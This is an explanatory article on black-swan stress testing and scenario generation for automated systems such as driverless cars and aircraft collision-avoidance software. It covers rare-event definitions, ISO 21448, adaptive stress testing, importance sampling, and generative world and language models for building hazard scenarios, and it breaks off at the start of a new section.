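# Scenario generation and black-swan stress testing for AI decision systems

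## What is black-swan stress testing, and why not simply wait for experience?

Black-swan stress testing tests an automated system on simulated rare and severe events before it encounters them in service. The systems include driverless cars, collision-avoidance software in aircraft, trading programs and language-model agents. People write some test events by hand, and search algorithms and generative models produce others. The tester wants to learn how the system fails while the consequences of failure are still small.

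After heavy rain, a driverless car on a road with a 40 mph limit may encounter standing water across its lane. It can stop, turn back or drive through, and the right choice depends on the water's depth, which its sensors may measure badly. In April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio detected such water and continued at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

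A *scenario* is a described or simulated course of events that a system must deal with, including the starting situation and what others do. Here it includes the rain, the road, the depth of the water and perhaps a van following too closely. The *system under test* is the automated system whose decisions the tester wants to try, here the driving software and not the tyres or the drains. A *stress test* is a trial of how a system or institution holds up under conditions much harsher than usual. Dent, Westwood and Segoviano (2016), in *Stress testing of banks*, compare it to a doctor putting a patient on a treadmill and watching pulse and blood pressure. Deep water on a fast road is a *tail event*, one from the rare, extreme end of a probability distribution. A given road has almost no water on it most days, and only very rarely enough to float a car.

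The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions (places, speeds, weather) in which an automated vehicle is approved to drive. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed this domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flood risk was high. Narrowing the domain is quick, but it only helps with conditions that somebody has already identified.

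### What makes an event a black swan

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability, gave the term "black swan" its present meaning in his book *The Black Swan*. People in the Old World believed all swans were white until they saw Australia's black ones. In the book's prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb gives a black swan three attributes: nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, it has an extreme impact, and people afterwards make up explanations that make it seem predictable. This hindsight can mislead testers. After an accident, the missing test looks obvious, and a team that has just added it may overestimate its chances of identifying the next missing test.

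Taleb also rejects the idea of an "objective Black Swan" that would be the same for every observer. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who carried them out. A black swan is therefore an event of great consequence that a given group of people had not considered. For example, a flooded underpass might surprise a software team but not people who drive in Texas.

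A team cannot list its own black swans, because any scenario it lists is one it has already considered. It can, however, ask people who know things it doesn't, or use a machine to generate scenarios that nobody on the team had thought of.

In *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, Aven (2015) defines black swans relative to what someone knows and distinguishes three kinds: events nobody knew of, events others knew of but we did not, and events we knew of but judged to have negligible probability. Some risk researchers would keep the term for events unknown to everyone, because they think the wider use leads to bad risk management. For testing, the wider use seems more helpful, since an event that somebody knew about or dismissed can be put into a simulator.

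A tester also needs to know what material there is to work with, and that gives a slightly different division into three cases.

Some events are *rare but known*. Floods, for example, are in weather records and drivers' handbooks. A person can write the scenario directly and estimate how often it occurs. When a team fails to prepare for such an event, it is usually because they knew about it but put the work off.

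Some black swans are unforeseen combinations of familiar conditions. For example, a road might be flooded while a power cut has put out the traffic lights and a police officer is waving cars onto the wrong side of the road. A list of 50 conditions contains 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and 230,300 sets of four, which is far too many to write out by hand, though a computer can work through a good part of them.

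A scenario is *never conceived* when the parts needed to build it are missing from the list. If a simulator's builders never included standing water, no search inside it will find a flood, however long the search runs.

An unlucky combination of events is popularly called a "perfect storm". In *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”*, Paté-Cornell (2012) uses black swans to represent uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge and perfect storms to represent uncertainty that comes from chance. She adds that industry and government have used both as excuses to wait for an accident before acting. She advises watching for precursors and near misses, and reinforcing the system in advance.

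Taleb's advice is partly an argument against scenario lists. He thinks it is much easier to make a system robust to errors than to improve predictions, and he cites the Maginot Line as a warning. The French fortified the previous German invasion route, and Hitler's army went around it. A test suite that adds a flood scenario only after each flood has the same weakness. His objection applies less to using a large, varied set of scenarios to check whether a system behaves sensibly when its assumptions fail than to using scenarios as forecasts, because such a check tests robustness.

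### Known and unknown scenarios in the driving standard

The car industry has an official version of the known/unknown distinction in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). This standard from the International Organization for Standardization covers harm done by a vehicle in which nothing is broken, while a separate series, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip. ISO 21448 deals with "functional insufficiencies", where either the specification left something out or the technology falls short of what the task requires. An insufficiency can lie dormant for years until a *triggering condition*, a particular feature of a scenario, sets it off. For example, if designers never specified how a car should respond to an uncommon road sign, the omission causes no harm until the car encounters that sign.

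The standard's forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), was mainly for emergency braking and for driver assistance at automation levels 1 and 2. The 2022 edition covers levels 1 to 5, with level 5 being full automation.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by two questions, whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows of them. That makes four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
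|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The work aims to shrink the right-hand column. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes this goal as reducing the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. (SOTIF is the industry's abbreviation of the standard's title.) *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how a scenario moves through the table. When a simulated layout makes the navigation software cross a safety boundary, it exposes a scenario from area 3. Once the engineers record it, the scenario belongs to area 2. They then change the system, and the scenario moves to area 1 when they can show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

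"Known" here means known to the developer, so the table, like Taleb's term, depends on the observer. Area 3 includes ordinary rare events that the team overlooked, combinations that nobody tried, and things that nobody has conceived. Engineers can count the scenarios in area 2 but not those in area 3. The standard still requires evidence about area 3. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that developers must show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets their acceptance criteria. The standard also requires them to keep monitoring the vehicles in the field. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the industry testing-standards body ASAM, describes the aim as a car that behaves safely in the known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unknown and unsafe ones.

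The natural way to measure that likelihood is to put cars on the road and wait.

### How many miles would experience take?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how long the wait would be for self-driving cars. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a company wants to show, through test driving alone, that its cars' death rate is no higher than this.

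The most favourable outcome is a test with no deaths at all. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate per mile, the probability of seeing none over a given distance is

exp(−rate × miles).

Now suppose that the cars are in truth exactly as deadly as human drivers. They might still get through the test without a death, by luck. To claim 95% confidence, the company must drive far enough that such luck would occur only one time in twenty:

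exp(−rate × miles) = 0.05

rate × miles = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00

miles ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million.

A worse car would be even less likely to get that far without a death, so the clean record rules out worse cars too, at the same confidence. Kalra and Paddock reach the figure through a per-mile reliability formula that gives practically the same result. They estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. If one death occurs, the same level of safety can still be shown, but the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

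Answering stricter questions takes far more driving. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that a car with a death rate 20% below the human one is better, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same 100 cars. About 99 people would die in crashes during that test. Human drivers would have killed about 124 over the same distance, so delaying the release of a better car would also lead to deaths.

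We can learn about more common harms from experience because the wait is short. By the same method, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, are enough to support the simplest claim.

Part of this argument is out of date. In 2016 the largest test fleet, Google's, had only 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo's flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles. If that many cars drove nonstop, which is a generous assumption, they would cover 275 million miles in about four months. A big operator could therefore complete the simplest test, although the 11 billion miles would still take nearly 14 years.

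But those miles are driven after release, with the public as test subjects, so a developer who wants an answer before release cannot use them. Software also changes, and after each substantial change it is unclear how far the old miles count for the new version. A good average also reveals little about particular dangers. A situation that arises on average once in 300 million miles has a 40% chance of not occurring in 275 million. Song, Hu and colleagues write in *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving* that many failures of automated driving occur in rare cases inside the operational design domain, near its boundary or on the way out of it. They consider it impractical to expose all of these failures by driving.

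Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods, such as simulation and scenario testing, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even with these methods.

### Where the methods came from, and what they are for

Several fields began simulating trouble, each for its own reasons. From the late 1920s, Edwin Link's mechanical trainer let pilots practise flying on instruments without leaving the ground. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote step-by-step accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and unfold, and called them "scenarios", a word he took from film. Planners at the oil company Shell adapted the method, and before the oil shock of October 1973 they had presented managers with a future in which the producing countries restricted supply and prices jumped. Banks followed in the early 1990s. As Dent and colleagues recount, trading desks tested their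 current holdings against past disasters such as the 1987 stock-market crash, then added invented ones because past crises seldom repeat. The scenarios in use before the global financial crisis proved much milder than the crisis, and from 2009 regulators ran large stress tests of their own.

These predecessors used scenarios for different purposes, and so do people who test automated systems. A scenario can be used for training, estimating risk or finding faults, and what makes it good depends on the use.

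In *training*, a pilot practises on the scenario or a learning system adjusts its behaviour to it. The lesson has to carry over to situations that differ from the exercise, and a car that learns to stop at every puddle has learned the wrong lesson. Once a system has trained on a scenario, that scenario is no longer a good test of how the system handles something new.

*Estimating risk* requires frequencies. The expected harm per mile is the sum, over all scenarios, of how often each occurs per mile multiplied by the chance that it ends in harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a flooded fast road once every 2 million miles and has an accident in one of every 50 such encounters. Flooded roads would then cause one accident per 100 million miles. A simulator can estimate the chance of an accident in each encounter, but the frequency of encounters has to come from weather and traffic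 records. The estimate also leaves out the harm from any scenario missing from the list, however dangerous that scenario is.

To *find faults*, a tester needs only a course of events that could really happen and that makes the system fail. How often those events happen matters later, when someone has to decide which faults to repair first. *Any2Critical* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that draws on more than 5,000 US accident records to set up dangerous traffic situations in simulation. On average across several driving systems, 89.69% of its scenarios ended in a collision. That rate measures how reliably the generator sets up a crash, which is useful for finding faults, but it doesn't show how often such situations arise on real roads.

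## How does a computer search for rare failures?

A good system gets through almost every simulated drive, so a tester who picks drives at random may run thousands without seeing a failure. A search algorithm picks the simulated events deliberately. How it should pick them depends on whether the tester wants to find any failure, find the most likely one, or estimate the probability of failure.

Finding any failure is the easiest task, because a single crash is enough. But an unconstrained search can nearly always produce a crash, including one that no driver could avoid. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. They search for the most likely failure instead, because engineers have more use for a failure that might plausibly happen.

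Estimating the probability of failure requires more than finding one failure, because the tester needs examples of all the main ways the system fails, in proportion to how likely each one is.

A search that finds no failures does not prove that the system is safe. *Formal verification*, which exhaustively checks a mathematical model of the system, can prove that a failure is impossible within that model. But Lee and colleagues note that it works poorly on large and complex systems, so testers use simulation instead.

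### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its choices by trial and error to raise a numerical score called the reward.

The simulator contains the system under test and its surroundings. Ordinarily it draws the behaviour of the surroundings at random, such as a gust of wind, a pedestrian's next step or an error in a sensor reading. In adaptive stress testing, the search program chooses these *disturbances* instead. The testers build a probability model from data or expert judgement to specify how likely each disturbance is.

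1. The simulator starts from a fixed situation.
2. The search program chooses a disturbance, the system under test reacts, and the simulator moves forward one time step.
3. The logarithm of the disturbance's probability goes into the score. Unlikely disturbances have very negative logarithms, so they cost more.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the system fails or time runs out. A failure earns a fixed bonus, which may be zero. A trial without a failure loses points according to the *miss distance*, such as the smallest gap between two aircraft.
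5. The search program adjusts its choices in the light of the total score and begins another trial.

Early trials rarely end in a failure, so the program needs the miss distance to measure how close each one came.

Suppose a pedestrian beside a road takes three steps. At each step the pedestrian holds course with probability 0.89, drifts towards the road with probability 0.10 or darts into it with probability 0.01. A crash earns no bonus, and a miss loses one point per metre.

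| Pedestrian's steps | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Ending | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, drift, drift | 0.0010 | −6.91 | Crash | −6.91 |
| Hold, hold, dart | 0.0079 | −4.84 | Crash | −4.84 |
| Hold, hold, hold | 0.7050 | −0.35 | Miss by 20 m | −20.35 |

The best score goes to the likelier of the two crashes. This is no accident, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities:

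log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ = log (p₁ × p₂ × p₃).

The product in brackets is the probability of the whole path, and a logarithm rises with its argument. Every crash gets the same bonus, so the crash with the highest sum is also the most probable one.

The argument holds only if every crash outscores every harmless path. If the pedestrian who held course had missed the car by only 2 m, that path would have scored −2.35, higher than both crashes. Testers prevent this by making the bonus or the penalty large.

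The search also has to stop at some point. It returns the most likely failure it has found, but a more likely one may remain undiscovered.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, collision-avoidance software that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace an older system, TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

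Each simulated encounter lasted at most 50 steps of one second. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction from the software. Every simulated pilot followed each instruction exactly, after a delay of five seconds for the first instruction and three seconds for later ones. The sensors made no errors.

The prototype was a compiled program whose internal state the search could not read or set. Lee and colleagues therefore had the search choose *seeds*, the starting numbers of a random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same disturbances, so the search could return to any earlier moment by replaying them. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible choices and spends most trials on branches that have scored well, while still exploring those it has rarely tried.

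The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 trials per encounter, and in 25 of 100 encounters among three aircraft, with 1,000 trials per encounter. Plain random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. These shares are not accident rates, since the aircraft started on courses likely to bring them together and the search then made near-collisions more likely. For the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, nobody knows whether a near-collision was impossible or the search missed it.

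In one failure, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so a pilot told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages because the software coordinates aircraft in pairs. The software then instructed them all to follow the same climb rate, which did not separate them. The developers already knew of this problem, so the search had rediscovered a real defect. Many of the other failures required very aggressive flying. Lee and colleagues give a probability density for each path, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the altitude crossing. These densities help to rank paths, but they are not the probability of a near-collision per flight.

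Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side, rewarding the search when one failed and the other did not. One search from 2,700 starting situations found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed, and a second search found 39 on which only TCAS failed. Developers can use the same comparison after a software update to find what the new version does worse than the old one.

### A pedestrian at a crossing

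Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018) applied the method to self-driving cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. A simulated car approached a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. Its driving program treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to stop behind and ignored anyone still on the pavement. The search controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed.

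Researchers compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances. Both methods found collisions in all three set-ups. A score closer to zero means the collision is more likely.

| Set-up | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, neural network | Score, tree search | Score, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
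| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues write that the neural network needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search needed. That holds for two set-ups, but the share was 43% in the one with the pedestrian 4 m away. The tree-search counts also cover 100 runs each. A single tree-search run in the 4 m set-up reached a collision after about 18,500 steps on average, so the neural network was not faster in every set-up.

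Of the three set-ups, only the one with the pedestrian 4 m away produced a collision that was the car's fault. The pedestrian walked into the road almost normally, and the car reacted too late because it ignored anyone who had not stepped off the kerb. The remedy is to make the car monitor the area beyond the kerb. In the other two set-ups the pedestrian was to blame, and engineers learned nothing about how to improve the car. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions that are the car's fault, though that requires a formal rule for assigning blame.

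The paper's score also departs from the method's theory. It replaces the log-probability with a penalty of log(1 + M), where M is the *Mahalanobis distance*, a measure of how far a disturbance lies from the average, scaled by its usual spread. Under the paper's bell-curve model of pedestrians, the true log-probability falls with the square of M, so the two measures can rank paths in opposite orders. For example, the penalty is 2.4 for one violent movement with M = 10 and 6.9 in total for ten mild ones with M = 1. Under the bell curve, the violent movement lowers the log-probability by 50 and the mild ones lower it by 5 in total. The score therefore favours rare jolts over gentle drifts, and the "most likely" collision in these results is only approximately the most likely.

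### A commercial truck

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test scenario, another vehicle cut in front of the truck on a highway while the search distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never collided in 2,000 plain random runs, but that result still allows a collision rate of up to about 0.15% at 95% confidence.

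After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs. Warner and colleagues also tried a generative method that keeps the 30% of error patterns that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a model on them, generates new patterns and repeats. This method caused nine collisions in 300 runs. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid a collision. In the other five, the planner failed.

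The nine collisions were also far more likely, with an average log-probability of about −1,491, against −2,870 for adaptive stress testing, which is designed to find likely failures. Adaptive stress testing kept repeating one pattern of errors. When Warner and colleagues reduced the penalty for trials without a collision, the search found fewer but more likely collisions. The result is encouraging for fault-finding in commercial software, but it covers a single manoeuvre. Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, funded the work and supplied three of its authors.

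To turn collision counts from an altered simulation into a probability, the tester has to correct for the alteration.

### Importance sampling

Suppose that a system fails in one run out of a million. In n plain runs the tester expects about np failures, where p is the failure probability, and the relative error of the estimate is roughly

1 / √(np).

Estimating the probability of failure with an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If one run in a million fails, collecting that many takes about 100 million runs.

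*Importance sampling* means simulating rare events more often than they naturally occur, then weighting the results to recover their true probability. Suppose a driving system crashes only when a neighbouring car cuts in and the car ahead then brakes hard. Each move has a natural probability of 0.001, so both occur in one run out of a million. The tester alters the simulator so that the cut-in has probability 0.5 and the braking 0.2, which makes one run in ten end in a crash.

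Counting these crashes at face value would give an absurdly high rate. Each one counts instead with a weight, its natural probability divided by its altered probability:

(0.001 / 0.5) × (0.001 / 0.2) = 0.00001.

Runs without a crash count as zero, and the estimate is the average over all runs. If a share q of the altered runs crash and all the weights are equal, the relative error is

√((1 − q) / (nq)).

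With q = 0.1, the relative error is √(9/n), which falls to 10% at n = 900, so the tester needs 900 runs instead of 100 million. About 90 of those runs crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001, so the estimated crash probability is 90 × 0.00001 / 900, or one in a million.

Equal weights are a simplification that leaves the number of crashes as the only source of randomness. In real traffic, cars can crash in many ways, and the altered simulator makes some of them much more common than others.

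Suppose the system can also crash when an oncoming car drifts across the centre line. This also happens in one natural run out of a million, so the true crash probability is two in a million. The altered simulator mostly generates cut-ins and produces the drifting-car crash only once in 10 million runs. Each such crash has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.0000001 = 10.

The drifting car appears in only about one in 11,000 tests of 900 runs each. In the other tests, the estimate comes out near one in a million, half the true value, with an apparent error of about 10%, and the tester can't tell from the runs that anything is wrong. When the drifting car does appear, that single run adds 10/900 to the estimate, making it more than 5,000 times the true value. The estimates still average to the true value over very many tests, but nobody runs that many. Getting the actual error down to 10% would take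 about 250 million runs, five times as many as plain simulation.

If the altered simulator never produces the drifting car, more runs cannot correct the estimate. Every event that could contribute to a crash must still have some chance of occurring.

### Learning which events to sample

The hard part is knowing where the failures are before seeing many of them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, an early study from the AI company DeepMind, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) learned this from weaker versions of the system being tested. A partly trained system fails more often than the finished one, and often in similar situations. They used the training records to build a neural network that predicts how likely a failure is, given the starting situation.

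Researchers tested a failure predictor on a simulated racing car, which failed by hitting a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed by falling over. They sampled many starting situations and ran the one with the highest predicted risk. The typical fully trained humanoid fell once in 110,000 random runs, but using the predictor, they found a fall after about 33 runs. In the median case, this method needed 3,100 times fewer runs than random testing for the humanoid and 198 times fewer for the car.

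To estimate the failure probability, they used the predictor to choose the altered distribution and then weighted the results. The gains were much smaller than for search, because a search can stop at the first failure while an estimate has to account for all of them. Getting within a factor of three of the true value, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 runs instead of 510,000 for the humanoid (34 times fewer) and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car (14 times fewer).

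The approach depends on the finished system failing in ways related to its earlier failures. If it has acquired a new weakness, the predictor may rate the dangerous situations as safe, and the estimate will usually be too low. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues propose running plain simulation alongside and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of simulation. They also tried rerunning the situations that had caused failures in training. This found no failures in one humanoid, because the system had learned to handle those situations but still failed in others.

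Traffic is harder to sample than a single starting situation. Many vehicles make a decision every fraction of a second, and nearly all those decisions have no bearing on a crash. When a neural network learns from all of them, the uninformative moments obscure the few informative ones. Feng, Sun and colleagues (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023) removed the uninformative moments from the training data and joined up the rest. In one experiment, this discarded 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause a car crash, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress.

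To estimate crash rates, the network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby vehicle will make a hostile manoeuvre. The other vehicles drive as they do in recorded traffic. The training score penalises each crash according to its weight, which discourages sampling that would give some crashes huge weights.

Feng and colleagues claim a speed-up of between 1,000 and 100,000 times. In simulation, they measured speed-ups of about 940 to 2,370 times. On a two-lane highway, for example, they needed about 91,000 runs to get an estimate within 30% at 90% confidence, while plain simulation needed 190 million. The 100,000 figure comes from two test tracks, where a real car drove among simulated vehicles. On those tracks, 156 and 117 runs replaced about 25 million and 21 million.

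The highway experiment also shows that unequal weights increase the number of runs needed. Crashes occurred in about one altered run in 310. If every crash had carried the same weight, roughly 9,300 runs would have given the same precision, but the experiment used about ten times as many.

Feng and colleagues also encountered the underestimation problem. In one variant, the network trained on runs from its own sampling policy, which changed during training. Crashes became more frequent, which looked like progress, but the estimated crash rate was too low. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy.

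### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since applied this approach to Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. *TeraSim* (2025) used about 6,000 simulated runs over 936 hours of computing to estimate the crash rate of Autoware's planning module at 4.16 per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, estimated 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The ratio halved mainly because the second study used a higher human crash rate for comparison, 3.00 per million miles instead of 1.86.

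These estimates give a crash rate for a whole drive through city traffic, which a list of separate scenarios cannot provide. But they are an easy test of the sampling method, because a system that crashes once in 330 miles would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 simulated miles, enough to estimate the rate with a 10% error using ordinary sampling. A system that crashes as rarely as human drivers would be a harder test, since ordinary sampling would need about 33 million miles to reach the same precision.

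The tests exposed faults that nobody had listed. The system could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly, and its developers fixed the problem after Liu and colleagues reported it. Liu and colleagues also tested the system separately on 14 ordinary driving skills, and it passed six. When a pedestrian crossed away from a marked crossing, the system hit them in 79% of cases. Testing a car only on rare combinations makes little sense if it fails in common situations.

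Researchers have also applied importance sampling to generative models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal parameters to make a rare output common, then correct the estimate for that change. They use this method for events with probabilities as low as one in a billion.

### The simulator's menu

All these methods explore only the disturbances the simulator includes. Lee and colleagues varied how pilots flew but assumed perfect sensors and perfect obedience. In the truck study, the search could change only the perceived position of one vehicle. Feng and colleagues varied road layouts and the movements of other vehicles, and left weather for later work. The Autoware tests took place in simulated daylight and sunny or cloudy weather, with a speed limit of 30 mph.

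None of these lists included the flooded road in San Antonio. A language model might suggest the flood and write the scenario, but someone would still have to model how the water affects the sensors and the car's grip, and the search would need a probability for the flood.

The probabilities used in the search come from the simulator's model, which simplifies reality. Koren and colleagues, for example, assumed that a pedestrian on average holds course, whatever the approaching car does. Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in which one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another. They judged these even rarer in reality than in their model, because real pilots receive an earlier warning about nearby traffic that the simulator left out.

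Human error is especially hard to model because recorded traffic contains few crashes. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a simulator in which a driver errs by failing to notice one of the six nearest road users for a while. They adjust the frequency of these errors until the simulated crashes resemble the recorded ones. The simulator then produces 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records. The rates are close partly because of this adjustment. The match is weak evidence about how the simulated drivers would behave around a driverless car, since the records describe people driving among people.

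Small errors in such a model can also compound, because the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If each of 50 disturbances on a path is 10% more likely in reality than in the model, the whole path is about 117 times more likely. More runs would not reveal the mistake, because they would only bring the estimate closer to the simulator's wrong answer.

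## Can generative models produce situations that nobody has recorded?

A search algorithm can only find events that its simulator already includes, but generative models may be able to add new ones. A *generative model* trains on a large collection of examples, such as videos, text or recorded traffic, and produces new examples that resemble them. Some generate what a car's sensors would register in an unusual scene, and others generate the events, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

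### A world model for driverless cars

A *world model* is a generative model that produces a simulated environment and responds to actions taken in it. In February 2026, Waymo announced one for driving, the Waymo World Model. It adapts Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos.

Most driving simulators of this type learn only from a company's own recordings, which don't include an elephant if the fleet has never encountered one. Genie 3's training videos cover much more of the world. But Waymo's cars use both cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and ordinary videos contain no lidar data. Waymo therefore trained the model further to generate lidar readings as well.

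A simulated drive works roughly like this:

1. An engineer supplies a starting point, which can be a recorded drive, a dashcam video, a road layout or a written prompt.
2. The world model generates what the car's cameras and lidar would register.
3. The driving software reacts, for example by braking, or the engineer dictates a different action.
4. The world model generates the readings for the next moment, with the car in its new position, and the cycle repeats.

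Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can change the *driving action*, for example by replaying a real encounter in which the car gave way to see what would have happened if it had gone ahead. Older methods reconstruct a recorded scene in three dimensions, and the image degrades when the simulated car strays far from the recorded route, because no camera captured what was there. A world model fills these gaps with invented detail. Engineers can also change the *scene layout*, which includes the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. Finally, they can use *language* to change the weather or the time of day, or to create a whole scene from a description.

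Waymo's published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a snow-covered street of palm trees, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo released the cul-de-sac example about two months before the San Antonio flood.

Waymo published videos of these scenes but no measurements. The Decoder, in *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, noted the lack of benchmark results and independent evaluations. Waymo gave no figure for how closely the generated lidar data match what a real sensor would register near a tornado or above flood water, and no evidence that using these scenes had made its cars safer. Fidelity would be difficult to measure because that requires real recordings of similar scenes, and Waymo built the model because such recordings hardly exist. Waymo says simulations converted from real video are the most realistic and factual.

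Long simulations are harder to generate than short ones because each moment builds on earlier ones. Genie 3 has a better memory than its predecessors. The Ars Technica article *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* reports that an object still looks the same when the viewer looks away and back. But *World model-based long-tail and scenario-specific generation for autonomous driving* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists unrealistic "hallucinations" and errors that build up over many steps among the main unsolved problems. When a car crashes in a generated scene, engineers therefore have to find out whether the software misjudged the hazard or a flaw in the simulated data caused the crash.

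One partial check is to show the same scene to several driving systems. In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated photorealistic videos of hostile driving, which raised the collision rates of leading driving models. Scenes that caused one model to fail often caused others to fail too. A shared failure is unlikely to come from a quirk of a single model, although a visual flaw in the videos could cause them all to fail.

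### Language models that invent the danger

A world model can generate a flood scene on request, but someone has to think of requesting one. Language models can do part of that work. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents ScenGE, a generator that turns a harmless traffic scene into a dangerous one.

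1. The tester describes an ordinary scene, such as a car driving across a corner.
2. ScenGE looks up relevant entries in a small library. The library holds 27 driving rules from American, German and Chinese manuals, 100 questions from driving tests, and 14 common situations that lead to accidents.
3. A language model uses these entries to invent an adversary. It decides what the adversary is, where it starts and what dangerous thing it does.
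4. The language model writes the scene as code, and CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, runs it.
5. ScenGE adds ten background vehicles and picks the four that matter most to the encounter. It then adjusts their paths so that they crowd the car under test and block its view of the adversary. A penalty on abrupt movements keeps the paths smooth.

In one result, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck while one vehicle blocks the car's view and another occupies the lane it might have swerved into.

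Liu, Guo and colleagues tried 800 scenarios from each generator on three driving programs trained by reinforcement learning. On average, 82.0% of ScenGE's scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 75.1% for ChatScene, the best of five earlier generators, and 40.1% to 49.3% for the other four. The paper's headline gain of 31.96% is the difference, in percentage points, between ScenGE and the average of all five. Its lead over ChatScene is only 6.9 points, and ChatScene caused more collisions in two of the eight traffic situations.

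The effect was much smaller on LMDrive, a driving system based on a model that processes images and language. Its driving score was 87.7 out of 100 with no other traffic, 83.7 with the adversary, and 80.4 with the background vehicles as well. The high collision rate therefore depends a good deal on the three programs ScenGE was tested against.

Two further tests assessed realism. Thirty licensed drivers watched 40 clips and rated them 4.77 out of 5 for plausibility and 4.93 for danger on average. All the clips came from ScenGE, so we don't know how the same drivers would have rated recordings of real near misses. Liu, Guo and colleagues also staged two scenarios on a closed road with a real automated vehicle, running each 15 times. The vehicle failed to react in time to an emerging pedestrian in 11 of the 15 runs, and failed to avoid a scooter during a left turn in 9 of 15. The road tests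 are better evidence than the ratings because they show that the scenarios can physically happen and that a real vehicle handles them badly. However, both hazards would already be familiar to any driving instructor.

### A language model steering recorded traffic

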